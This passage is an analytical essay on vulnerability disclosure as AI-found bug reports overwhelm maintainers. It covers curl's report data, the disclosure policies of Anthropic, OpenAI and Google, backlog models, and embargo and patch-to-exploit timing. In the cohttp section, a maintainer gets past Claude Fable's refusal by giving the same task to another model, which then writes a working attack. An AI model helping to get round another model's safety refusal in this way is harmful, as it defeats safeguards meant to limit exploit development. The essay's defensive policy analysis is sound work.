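Someone also has to take responsibility for the report and answer questions about it, sometimes for months. Stenberg wants that person to write the opening paragraph, which should explain in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it does. Stenberg thinks a reporter who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. Tong's report had a named finder and included a complete setup for reproducing the flaw, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours.

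Syed and Khan propose FedTrust-CVDv2, a framework that uses software to enforce human responsibility. It blocks a report or publication unless a person has approved that exact step. Each approval covers one version of the evidence, one text and one set of recipients, and it expires. A private report needs credible observations and one responsible reviewer, while a public advisory can require stronger evidence and several signatures. An AI system may draft the text but can't sign it.

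Syed and Khan's experiment tests much less than this. They wrote 27 kinds of test case, one valid and 26 with a single deliberate fault, and made 25 copies of each. The program accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 faulty ones. When they removed safeguards one at a time, each removal let through between 25 and 75 faulty cases.

Since Syed and Khan wrote both the rules and the faults, the result shows only that the program enforces its own rules. They acknowledge that it doesn't show faster disclosure or fewer attacks. PHP's maintainers never used the framework, and Syed and Khan applied it to the public facts afterwards. Asking for stronger evidence before publication than before a private report is sensible and needs no special software. The rest of the framework needs a trial with real maintainers, who would have to find time for the extra approvals.

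### How the reports to curl changed

curl's records show what happens when finders skip these steps, and what happens when AI systems get better at some of them. When the project's bug bounty was six years old, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 vulnerabilities, classed 104 reports as ordinary bugs and marked only 11 as "AI slop".

Invented reports then became a serious problem during 2025. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October. The function named in the report didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugging output was made up. curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. Stenberg wrote in a weekly letter of 12 February 2026 that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still slop. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had just left,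 but still paid no rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

The reports that followed were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models were probably the main reason. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

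| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | False or invented reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 11 marked as AI slop; most others did not apply |
| 2026, before November | 15–16% in spring | About 43% | Invented reports "practically gone" since spring |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

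The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities in spring 2026 was almost the same as in the bounty's first six years, but the share that were ordinary bugs roughly doubled. These reports describe a real bug but mistake it for a security problem, and they take more work to check than nonsense reports. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer.

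The last row of the table comes from *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg's fuller account of Anthropic's opt-in scanner. On 5 November Anthropic's system sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one automated email. curl's maintainers decided that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was the backwards finding. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

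AI tools have improved much by another measure, the share of the issues they report that are real. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 17 October 2025, curl finished checking 809 possible issues from two AI tools that month, and about 15% were real problems of any kind. In the November 2026 batch, 41 of 45 (91%) were real problems. The tools were different, so the comparison is rough.

Human involvement doesn't remove the difficulty either. In June 2026 an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. A week later the curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's letter of 12 June 2026.

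Ignoring AI-assisted reports because so few of them are serious would still be a mistake. Tong found the September flaw with OSS-Scanner. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the release that fixed it also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

Large AI developers now find some of the largest numbers of vulnerabilities, so their rules for reporting them matter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) both cover flaws found by AI systems. Google's general policy has no clauses on AI.

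| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A researcher has "generally" confirmed each finding | A security engineer reviews every automated find | No clause |
| Proposed fix | Included where the tools produce one | No clause | No clause |
| Batching and pacing | No large volumes to one project before trying to agree a pace | No clause | No clause |
| Deadline before publishing | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None fixed; usually waits for consent | 90 days |
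| Extra time | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress | No fixed deadline to extend | Up to 14 days if a fix is scheduled |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish | 7 days |

OpenAI makes the firmest commitment on human review. Anthropic's commitment includes the word "generally", which allows many exceptions. Most of its reports go out without a check by an outside firm, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment unless its own staff confirm them. Google's practice seems better than its written policy, since Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI* reports that human experts validate Big Sleep's findings.

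Only Anthropic promises to adjust to a maintainer's capacity. OpenAI lists "high scale, low friction" among its principles and makes no promise about pace. Google commits to treating all vendors "strictly equally", which prevents favouritism but gives a project run by two volunteers the same 90 days as a large company. None of the three says whether it prefers to send findings together or one by one. Stenberg advises finders to ask the project which it prefers.

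Anthropic's clauses on pace and deadlines are also in tension. A project can ask for fewer reports at a time, but from January it will have much less time to fix each one. Anthropic has asked for more patience from researchers who report vulnerabilities to it. A version of its policy on HackerOne asks them to publish nothing until the company confirms in writing that they may.

Google is also trying out early notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, without technical details, so outsiders can see that a report is pending. The trial covers Big Sleep and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers (Willis, 2025). All three companies reserve the right to depart from their policies, so a maintainer can't treat any of these clauses as a guarantee.

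### A thousand true reports in a day

The traditional advice on responsible reporting was mostly about secrecy, so a finder could follow it perfectly today and still overwhelm a project with reports. Stenberg's slides quote a calculation by the software security company Contrast Security about one large business application. An AI scan cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each cost 128,000 dollars in labour, not including any fixes.

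The main reason to hold reports back is that AI can find faults faster than projects can check the reports. If a project can check five reports a day, sending it a thousand at once doesn't protect users any sooner, and may make an urgent one hard to spot. Many of the AI findings at curl concern faults that no user has run into. A finder who holds such reports for a few weeks probably does little harm, and can use the time to remove duplicates and prepare patches.

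But unreported flaws remain in the code, and attackers can use similar tools to find them. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the 45 findings in November, someone else would probably have found them. A maintainer who doesn't know about a backlog can't raise money to deal with it or drop the worst code. The finder's collection of unreported flaws also becomes worth stealing. Anthropic's deadlines apply to flaws it has reported, so it could hold an unreported one indefinitely without missing a deadline.

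Given these objections, a finder should report serious flaws at once, however many there are. Sorting by severity isn't perfectly reliable, but Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. A finder can reasonably hold back minor flaws as long as the maintainer knows. The finder should tell the project roughly how many findings are waiting and how serious they look, let it choose the pace, and agree with it on a date to review the arrangement. OSS-Scanner came fairly close to this, since curl had volunteered, but it sent all 45 findings at once, which left Stenberg to file them gradually by hand.

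Holding flaws back without telling anyone is much harder to defend, even to spare volunteers. To encourage responsible reporting, a government could ask large finders to publish how many confirmed flaws they haven't yet reported, how serious those flaws are and how long the finders have held them.

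## Fixing flaws when reports outnumber maintainers

A report protects nobody until a maintainer fixes the flaw it describes. Reports waiting for a maintainer form a queue, which keeps growing if new reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws.

### When a backlog never stops growing

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of reports that reach a project each week. A share of them, p, describe real flaws. The repair rate, μ, is the number of real flaws the team can fix in a week. Real flaws arrive at a rate of pλ, so if pλ is larger than μ, the backlog grows by pλ − μ every week until p, λ or μ changes.

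In most projects, the same people check reports and fix flaws, so the repair rate falls as more reports arrive. Suppose they have C hours a week and need t hours to check a report and f hours to fix a real flaw. Checking takes tλ hours a week, which leaves time to fix at most (C − tλ)/f flaws. Substituting this for μ gives a more useful condition for the backlog to grow without limit, λ(t + pf) > C.

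Suppose a small project has 40 hours a week for security work. Checking a report takes two hours, half the reports describe real flaws, and fixing a real flaw takes eight hours, including tests and a release. These numbers are invented but not extreme, since curl's maintainers spend hours to days on each issue. An average report takes 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours, so the team can handle at most 6.7 reports a week.

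| Reports a week | Hours spent checking | Hours left for fixing | Real flaws reported | Real flaws fixed | Weekly growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 34 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At 20 reports a week, reading reports leaves the team no time to fix flaws. In practice, the team would leave some reports unread so that it could fix the flaws it already knew about. Unread reports would then pile up, and one of them might be urgent.

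Better reports can make the backlog worse. At ten reports a week, the team needs 32 hours if only 15% are real, and it keeps up comfortably. If 90% are real, it needs 92 hours. The extra hours go to worthwhile work, but a team that could handle mostly bad reports may fall behind when most of them are good.

A team working just under its capacity can also have a backlog, because reports arrive irregularly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a team that is busy 80% of the time has an average of four reports waiting or in progress, and a team that is busy 95% of the time has 19.

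### A model of discovery outpacing repair

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, June 2026) models a more elaborate version of this queue, for an organisation that runs many connected systems, but the first half of the model applies equally well to a software project.

Each system has a pool of undiscovered flaws, U. Developers add flaws at a rate η, searchers discover them at a rate d, and others disappear undiscovered at a rate χ, for instance when someone deletes old code. The pool therefore changes at the rate η − d − χ. AI multiplies the speed of discovery by k. Only a fraction of the discoveries need action, and these join a backlog that the organisation clears at a limited rate.

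Over a short period, the backlog stays stable if actionable discoveries arrive more slowly than the organisation can repair them. Faghani turns this into a critical value of k, the repair capacity divided by the arrival rate without AI. A team that uses half its capacity today can absorb at most a doubling of discovery.

The long run is more encouraging. Once the pool settles at a steady size, η − d − χ is zero, so d = η − χ, and k has dropped out of the equation. A faster search causes a temporary flood while it drains the old flaws. After that, the flow of reports depends on how many new flaws developers add and how many they remove without a report. (A stronger model can of course find flaws that an earlier one couldn't, which would start another flood.)

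Faghani also assumes that when the load exceeds what triage staff can handle, they rank flaws less well, and dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. AI may also shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, which would make each week of waiting more dangerous. The second half of the model covers break-ins that spread from one system to another. They die out if the organisation contains them faster than they spread, but a backlog makes spreading easier.

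The simulation had 260 systems and ran for 70 time steps, with AI speeding up discovery by factors from one to ten. Backlogs and break-ins increased with the speed of discovery. Faghani then tested some defences with discovery sped up by a factor of eight, on a network where a few hubs connect to many other systems.

| Defence | Backlog | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 |
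| Weakening the links between systems by 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, separating systems can work better than faster repair in such networks. But in these results, doubling repair capacity alone worked much better than weakening the links alone, and doing both added little further benefit.

Faghani chose all the simulation's parameters and describes the results as a qualitative check on how the model behaves. Working out how close a real project is to its limit would instead require records of its reports and working hours. For maintainers, the largest omission is the time spent rejecting findings that need no action, which the model doesn't count. In the worked example above, checking alone can take all of the team's time. The simulation's formula for break-ins also leaves out recovery, so systems can only get worse, although the stability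 condition for spreading assumes that organisations contain intrusions.

### Linux, Firefox and Microsoft

The best-known case of overload is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer, on the private list that receives its security reports. About two years ago, the list got two or three reports a week. That rose to around ten a week, with AI slop making up the difference, and since the start of 2026 it has been five to ten a day. Most of the reports are now correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers. Even five reports a day over a five-day week is 25, at least eight times the original rate. If each report took two hours to check, those 25 would take 50 hours.

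Duplicate reports have also become a daily problem. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained that they were wasting maintainers' time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, under the project's rules finders should treat AI-discovered flaws as public and send them straight to the maintainer of the affected code. The report must be short and include a tested way to reproduce the flaw. This moves work away from a small central team but reduces secrecy.

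Linux kernel releases show a similar but noisier trend. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* gives figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. Releases in the 6.x series fixed roughly 500 CVEs each, version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000, and version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500.

These numbers exaggerate the danger because the kernel team assigns CVEs very freely. It works on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug" (Jericho, 2026, *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*) and knows that some of its CVEs are not vulnerabilities. Epoch AI (2026) cites the same practice as a source of noise in CVE counts. AI's share of the growth is also uncertain. Torvalds blamed AI for an unusually large test release in September, but he was mostly joking. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted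 that the kernel already has a tag for AI-assisted changes that could be used to measure AI's role, but nobody had checked.

Mozilla coped much better, fixing 271 flaws for a single version of Firefox. Its engineers connected the AI models to the fuzzing system they already had, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Because Mozilla was both finder and maintainer, it could control how fast reports arrived, for example by pausing the search while its engineers caught up. It also had paid staff to write the fixes. A volunteer project that receives reports from strangers has neither advantage.

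Microsoft has greatly increased the number of flaws it fixes each month, from around 100 in late 2025 to 206 in June 2026 and 622 in July, then a record. It fixed 974 in September, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Hale (2026), in *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*, puts the October total at 1,415 and November's at 1,095, though Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counts 1,093 for November. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws.

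A rich company that owns its code can fix ten times as many flaws as it did a year earlier. But Microsoft could fix 1,400 flaws in a month while its backlog grew, and outsiders would have no way of telling, because these counts include only completed fixes.

### The year's CVE total

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, but the exact day depends on the source. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), VulnCheck counted 100,222 that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. A VulnCheck post of 9 November gave 93,450, but it probably used older data, since a rise of almost 7,000 in four days seems unlikely. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025, so the total has roughly doubled on any of these counts.

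Forecasters didn't expect this. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of emergency response teams, had forecast 2025 well. Its predicted range topped out at about 50,000 CVEs, and the final count was 49,972, according to Computer Weekly. In February, FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, but by the end of April the count was 46.3% above forecast (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). FIRST raised its forecast to 66,000, and the total passed that in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026).

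AI is probably the main cause of the growth. Cornelißen quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. But Help Net Security notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have both been adding old flaws to their records, which accounts for some of the growth.

A CVE total also measures how much work people have finished, because somebody has to check each flaw, agree on a description and publish it. FIRST's researchers note that a dip in the count often means staff were ill or on holiday. Even when the count is 100,000, a much larger number of flaws may still be waiting in private queues.

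In June, FIRST expected maintainers to face roughly twice the work, while organisations that install patches would see a steady load of urgent ones, because only a small and stable share of flaws is dangerous enough to need fast action. But if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of urgent flaws doubles too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more each month. Maintainers can still put off most findings for a while, but the number they can't put off is also growing.

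### How many of Anthropic's reports have led to fixes

Anthropic's dashboard is the best public record of what happens after an AI company reports flaws to open-source maintainers. On 22 May 2026, Coopersmith recorded 1,596 disclosed flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97 (6%) to Anthropic's knowledge. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched (12%).

While the share doubled, the backlog of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months, the number of disclosed flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of known patches by about 23.

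The percentage makes repair look worse than it is, because many of the reports are recent. Suppose a finder sends 100 reports a week and maintainers fix each one exactly eight weeks after it arrives. After 12 weeks, the maintainers have fixed 400 of the 1,200 reports, or 33%, although they will eventually fix every flaw. The percentage is even lower if the number of reports sent each week keeps rising.

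Anthropic made this point in May, when most of its reports were well inside the 90-day deadline. It also expected to miss some patches, because maintainers often fix flaws without announcing them. Anthropic then has to search for the changes with its own model. No outside firm checked most of the reports, and some don't describe vulnerabilities, so maintainers will rightly never patch those.

But recency can't explain everything. Even if all 629 patches known in November belonged to the 1,596 reports that maintainers already had in May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those reports after more than five months. Some of the patches belong to newer reports, so the true share is lower unless Anthropic has missed many patches or a large part of the early reports were duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic itself attributed the low number partly to "a genuine problem" of overloaded maintainers.

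Its average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw should be read with similar care, because the average can include only flaws that already have patches. In May, those were necessarily the ones patched quickly.

VulnCheck reaches a bleaker conclusion because it counted only 15 new fixes between early September and November, again using the ledger's status labels. But the dashboard's count of patches rose by about 200 over roughly the same period, from 421, as given in VulnCheck's earlier post *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, to 629. *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so slow reporting creates some unnecessary work.

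A government that wants to know whether repair is keeping up should ask finders what share of the confirmed flaws reported in a given month had a fix 90 days later. New reports don't distort this figure, and the government could compare it from month to month.

### Patches written by AI

AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them, but someone has to decide whether each fix is right. In the repair experiment on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, experts rejected about four in ten of the patches that had passed every automated test.

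AI-written patches can still save a lot of time. If the team with 40 hours a week takes two hours to read each proposed patch and four in ten are wrong, it spends a little over three hours for each good patch, compared with eight hours to write its own. It could then handle almost 11 reports a week instead of 6.7. At 20 reports a week, the patches would make no difference, because checking the reports would still take all 40 hours. To keep up, the team would also have to cut the time it spends checking each report from two hours to about 20 minutes.

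Patches that don't fix a serious flaw are much less welcome. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that AI had prompted a third to a half of the 648 patches his team handled for one release, and that these were low-priority fixes and clean-ups. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, as Tom's Hardware reported.

In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced that he would mostly stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. Slashdot reported that AI-generated work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he reviewed. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* also attributes his decision to the time reviewers lose to bad AI-written patches. When an experienced reviewer leaves, C falls for everyone else's patches as well.

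More flaws get fixed when the owner of the code asks for the patches. In three weeks, businesses that used Claude on their own software fixed over three times as many flaws as Anthropic's dashboard records for open-source projects after several months. People who report flaws to other projects can help by attaching a tested patch to each report of a serious flaw and leaving out clean-ups.

### Paying for maintainers' time

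The most direct way to raise a project's limit is to add hours. If each of the 4,458 reports without a known patch took six hours, as in the worked example, the whole backlog would take about 27,000 hours. That is a year's work for 15 engineers, or roughly three million dollars at 200,000 dollars each. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and new reports would keep arriving. Even so, the cost is small next to what organisations spend on patching their own systems. Hendrix and Faler mention that Bank of America alone brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found.

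Newly hired engineers don't yet know the code, however. The reports cover 680 projects, and a new engineer has to learn each one and earn the trust of the people who run it. Until then, the existing maintainers spend time reviewing the newcomer's work. Long-term pay for existing maintainers would probably do more than short-term outside help. The kernel's security list could add maintainers because Linux has a large pool of experienced developers, many of them employed by companies, but most of the 680 projects have no comparable pool.

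There is a good argument for requiring the finder to contribute engineering time. An AI company decides how many reports to send, gets publicity for them and leaves most of the work to volunteers. If it had to supply an hour of engineering for every hour of work it created, it would have a reason to report only flaws worth fixing. The counterargument is that the finder didn't create the flaws, and a company that owed engineering time for each report might stop reporting. That would be worse for users and contrary to what states are meant to encourage under norm 13(j).

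So far, the help finders give maintainers is voluntary and mostly software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that maintainers of critical projects can apply for free scanning, and eligible maintainers can apply for six months of free access to Claude. Free scanning makes reports arrive faster, and free access helps only maintainers who have time to use it. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that helps maintainers process reports. But when it launched Project Glasswing, it promised 25 times as much in free model use as in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI's joint programme with Trail of Bits provides engineers, which is closer to what maintainers lack.

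Governments are well placed to pay for this work, since everyone benefits from a fix in shared code and no single company has enough reason to fund it. The norm's text contains no recommendation that governments do so.

### Having less code to fix

Maintainers can also delete code that almost nobody needs, which removes its flaws (Faghani's χ) without anyone having to find, report or repair them. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that kernel developers have done this with old drivers and with the whole subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone technology that has mostly gone out of use. Obscure drivers are a sensible target because many AI findings concern them. The few people who still use the old equipment have to stay on an old version, which no longer gets fixes, or maintain the code themselves.

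Safer programming languages reduce η, the rate at which developers add new flaws. In C, a small mistake can let a program write outside the memory reserved for it or keep using memory it has already released. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November are memory errors of these kinds. The sample favours C code because automated systems can easily confirm a crash, but it suggests that changing languages would remove a large part of the work.

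Switching to a safer language wouldn't remove the other flaws. The same list includes flaws that let an attacker bypass a login or forge a security certificate, which programmers can introduce in any language. One of the memory errors is in a Rust source file, since Rust lets programmers switch off its protections where they need to. Rewriting old code also takes a lot of work from the same maintainers and can introduce new mistakes. For most projects, the realistic choice is to write new parts in a safer language and leave the old code until there is another reason to replace it. That does little for this year's backlog but reduces the steady flow of reports that remains after the current surge.

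### Whether the flood has peaked

In November 2026 Torvalds wrote in his weekly kernel message, quoted by Slashdot, that the flood of AI-prompted patches might be starting to ease. Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of a part of Linux called BPF, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true", but added that most other areas hadn't reached that point.

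The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* goes further and describes the BPF fixes as AI-written. If so, AI has helped maintainers fix flaws faster than reports arrive in at least one busy area. BPF may be a favourable case because it belongs to a well-staffed project and has an active lead developer.

Starovoitov's account fits the long-run half of Faghani's model, in which a fast search depletes the old flaws and reports then decline. The growing number of duplicates fits it too. When several finders keep reporting the same flaws, current tools may have fewer left to find, although similar tools would also produce duplicates if they all found the easy flaws first.

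Other evidence from the same weeks suggests the opposite. Stoakes cut back his reviewing within days of Torvalds's message, and Torvalds partly attributed the large size of that week's test release to AI fixes. Microsoft's total fell by more than 300 between October and November, but it had also fallen from July's record of 622 fixes to 421 before more than doubling. These figures all count finished work, so a fall could also mean that the people doing it were tired.

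Torvalds's hope is reasonable for well-staffed code that AI systems have already searched several times. It has little bearing on the hundreds of smaller projects on Anthropic's list, where known patches still arrive less than a sixth as fast as new reports.

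## Deciding how long to keep a flaw secret

Someone has to keep each unfixed flaw in a maintainer's backlog secret. AI lengthens the wait by adding reports to the queue, and it makes secrecy harder because other people with similar tools can find the same flaw or work it out from a patch. Norm 13(j) sets no deadline, so finders set their own. Google's Project Zero, whose 90-day limit became the convention, announced in November 2026 that it would cut this to 30 days by 2028.

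### What a deadline does

A deadline puts pressure on the maintainer, because the finder will publish the details on that date whether or not a fix exists. It also limits how long users are unaware of a danger they could reduce, for instance by switching off the affected software.

Project Zero (2019) explains that before it used deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. After Project Zero introduced a deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another released security updates twice as often. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws by the deadline. These are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors may have had other reasons to speed up, but the deadline probably explains much of the change.

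Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw made little difference in the short run, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack took a lot of skilled work, and anyone who could do that work could find other flaws anyway. AI has weakened this argument by greatly reducing the work needed to turn a report into an attack.

The best length for a disclosure deadline is not obvious. If other people will probably find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for a long time protects users less than it used to. But publishing an unfixed flaw also does more harm than it used to. A shorter deadline helps users mainly if it makes the fix arrive sooner, and an overloaded volunteer maintainer may not be able to work faster.

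### Project Zero's new rules

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Under the old rule, Project Zero published a flaw's details 30 days after the patch came out, to give users time to install it. If a vendor patched on day 47, the details appeared on day 77, and if it patched on day 90, they appeared on day 120. Now they appear on day 90 in both cases. The earlier a vendor patches, the more time it has to update its users before then, and a patch on day 90 leaves no time. Project Zero also dropped the 14 extra days that Google's general policy allows.

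Silvanovich's main reason is that attackers can now learn a flaw's details from a patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The other reason is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors about whether each one is fixed.

The deadline is the same for every flaw, however severe. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a maintainer who can't fix everything should start with the flaws that could do the most damage. Anthropic's rule from January helps a little more with that choice because it allows more time for less serious flaws.

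The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that suddenly shortening the disclosure period would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought vendors might prioritize Project Zero's reports over more dangerous ones from other finders, and that those with no hope of meeting the deadline could stop trying. For these reasons, Project Zero is shortening the period in stages, which gives vendors time to improve but doesn't solve the problem of less dangerous flaws being fixed first.

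Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has some exceptions. It keeps Google's seven-day limit for flaws already under attack and allows a delay when publication would probably harm users on a very large scale. Project Zero has granted exceptions five times in 12 years. The longest gave manufacturers 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

### Other finders during the embargo

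In April 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people complete purchases in an online shop without paying. The company replied that Anand was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw and not reported it.

Linux developers see the same pattern. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises an August talk in which Greg Kroah-Hartman said that very similar reports often arrive at almost the same time. He suspects that AI services pass one user's discovery on to others. A simpler explanation is that people are running similar models on the same code.

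As a rough model, suppose that hostile finders discover a flaw independently and at a steady rate, on average once every *m* days. The chance that none has found it after *T* days is then e^(−T/m). If there was one hostile finder for every ten honest ones in Anand's case, *m* is about 42 days. For comparison, the table includes a hard-to-find flaw that a hostile finder would discover once in five years.

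| Length of embargo | Chance the easy flaw is still secret | Chance the difficult flaw is still secret |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 85% | Over 99% |
| 30 days | 49% | 98% |
| 60 days | 24% | 97% |
| 90 days | 12% | 95% |

The ratio of hostile to honest finders is a guess, and discoveries probably come in bursts after the release of a new model. Still, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 makes a big difference for an easy flaw and hardly any for a difficult one. Nobody knows *m* in advance, but duplicate reports are a clue. A maintainer who receives the same serious flaw from two strangers in a week should assume that it won't stay secret and bring the release forward.

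### Copy Fail and the broken Linux embargo

On 29 April 2026 a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. The flaw affected nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. A researcher on the team had an idea about where to look, and an AI scan based on that idea took about an hour. The Decoder reports that within days, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers.

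Hyunwoo Kim, another researcher, saw at once that the repair was incomplete. Kim reported related flaws to the kernel's security team on 29 and 30 April and posted patches publicly without explaining how dangerous the flaws were. Linux developers often fix security flaws this way because they can review the code while only a small group knows why it matters.

On 7 May, Kim agreed with the Linux distributors on a five-day embargo so that they could prepare updates. Someone outside the group published details within hours. Kim then released a full account of the flaws, which became known as Dirty Frag, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

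The Decoder reports that the outsiders had found the problem independently, but Kim's patches had already been public for about a week and may have revealed it to them. The five-day embargo, short by normal standards, lasted less than a day.

### From a patch or a hint to an attack

An even smaller hint may have been enough in the case of cohttp, a library that programs written in OCaml use to exchange data over the web. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a private report that the library's maintainers received in August. The finder had used Anthropic's Claude Fable.

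Madhavapeddy, one of the maintainers, gave an AI agent only a rough idea of the kind of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused the task for security reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems. The agent wrote a working attack on a local test server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly on 14 August so that other developers could review it, according to Cornelißen's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026). About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving requests that tested for the flaw. The fixed version came out on 22 August, so anyone could study the fix for eight days before users had a release to install.

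Madhavapeddy infers, plausibly, that automated systems watch public code for security fixes. But websites constantly receive requests that test for this general type of flaw, so the requests in one site's logs could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's agent also built an attack from a hint in a minute, which is firmer evidence of how useful a hint is to an attacker because it doesn't depend on who sent the later requests.

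Anand ran a similar test on React, a widely used tool for building websites, and turned a published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. Measurements of real attacks count different things from these test times, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Case | Time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| cohttp, maintainer's test | Under 1 minute | Building an attack on a local server from a rough hint |
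| cohttp, website logs | About 10 minutes | From the public fix to the first suspicious requests at one site |
| React, Anand's test | 30 minutes | From reading the patch to an attack that could crash a test program |
| marimo, a programming tool | 9 hours | From the advisory to the first recorded attempt |
| Langflow, a tool for building AI agents | 20 hours | From the advisory to the first recorded attack |
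| Google's *M-Trends 2026* | −7 days | Average time from patch to first exploitation |

The last three figures come from Madhavapeddy's post. An average of minus seven days means that exploitation typically began a week before the patch. The average is negative because it includes flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers can learn from a patch. It also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. The average was about 63 days in 2018–19 and fell below zero in 2024, before today's models existed, so AI can't be the only cause of the drop.

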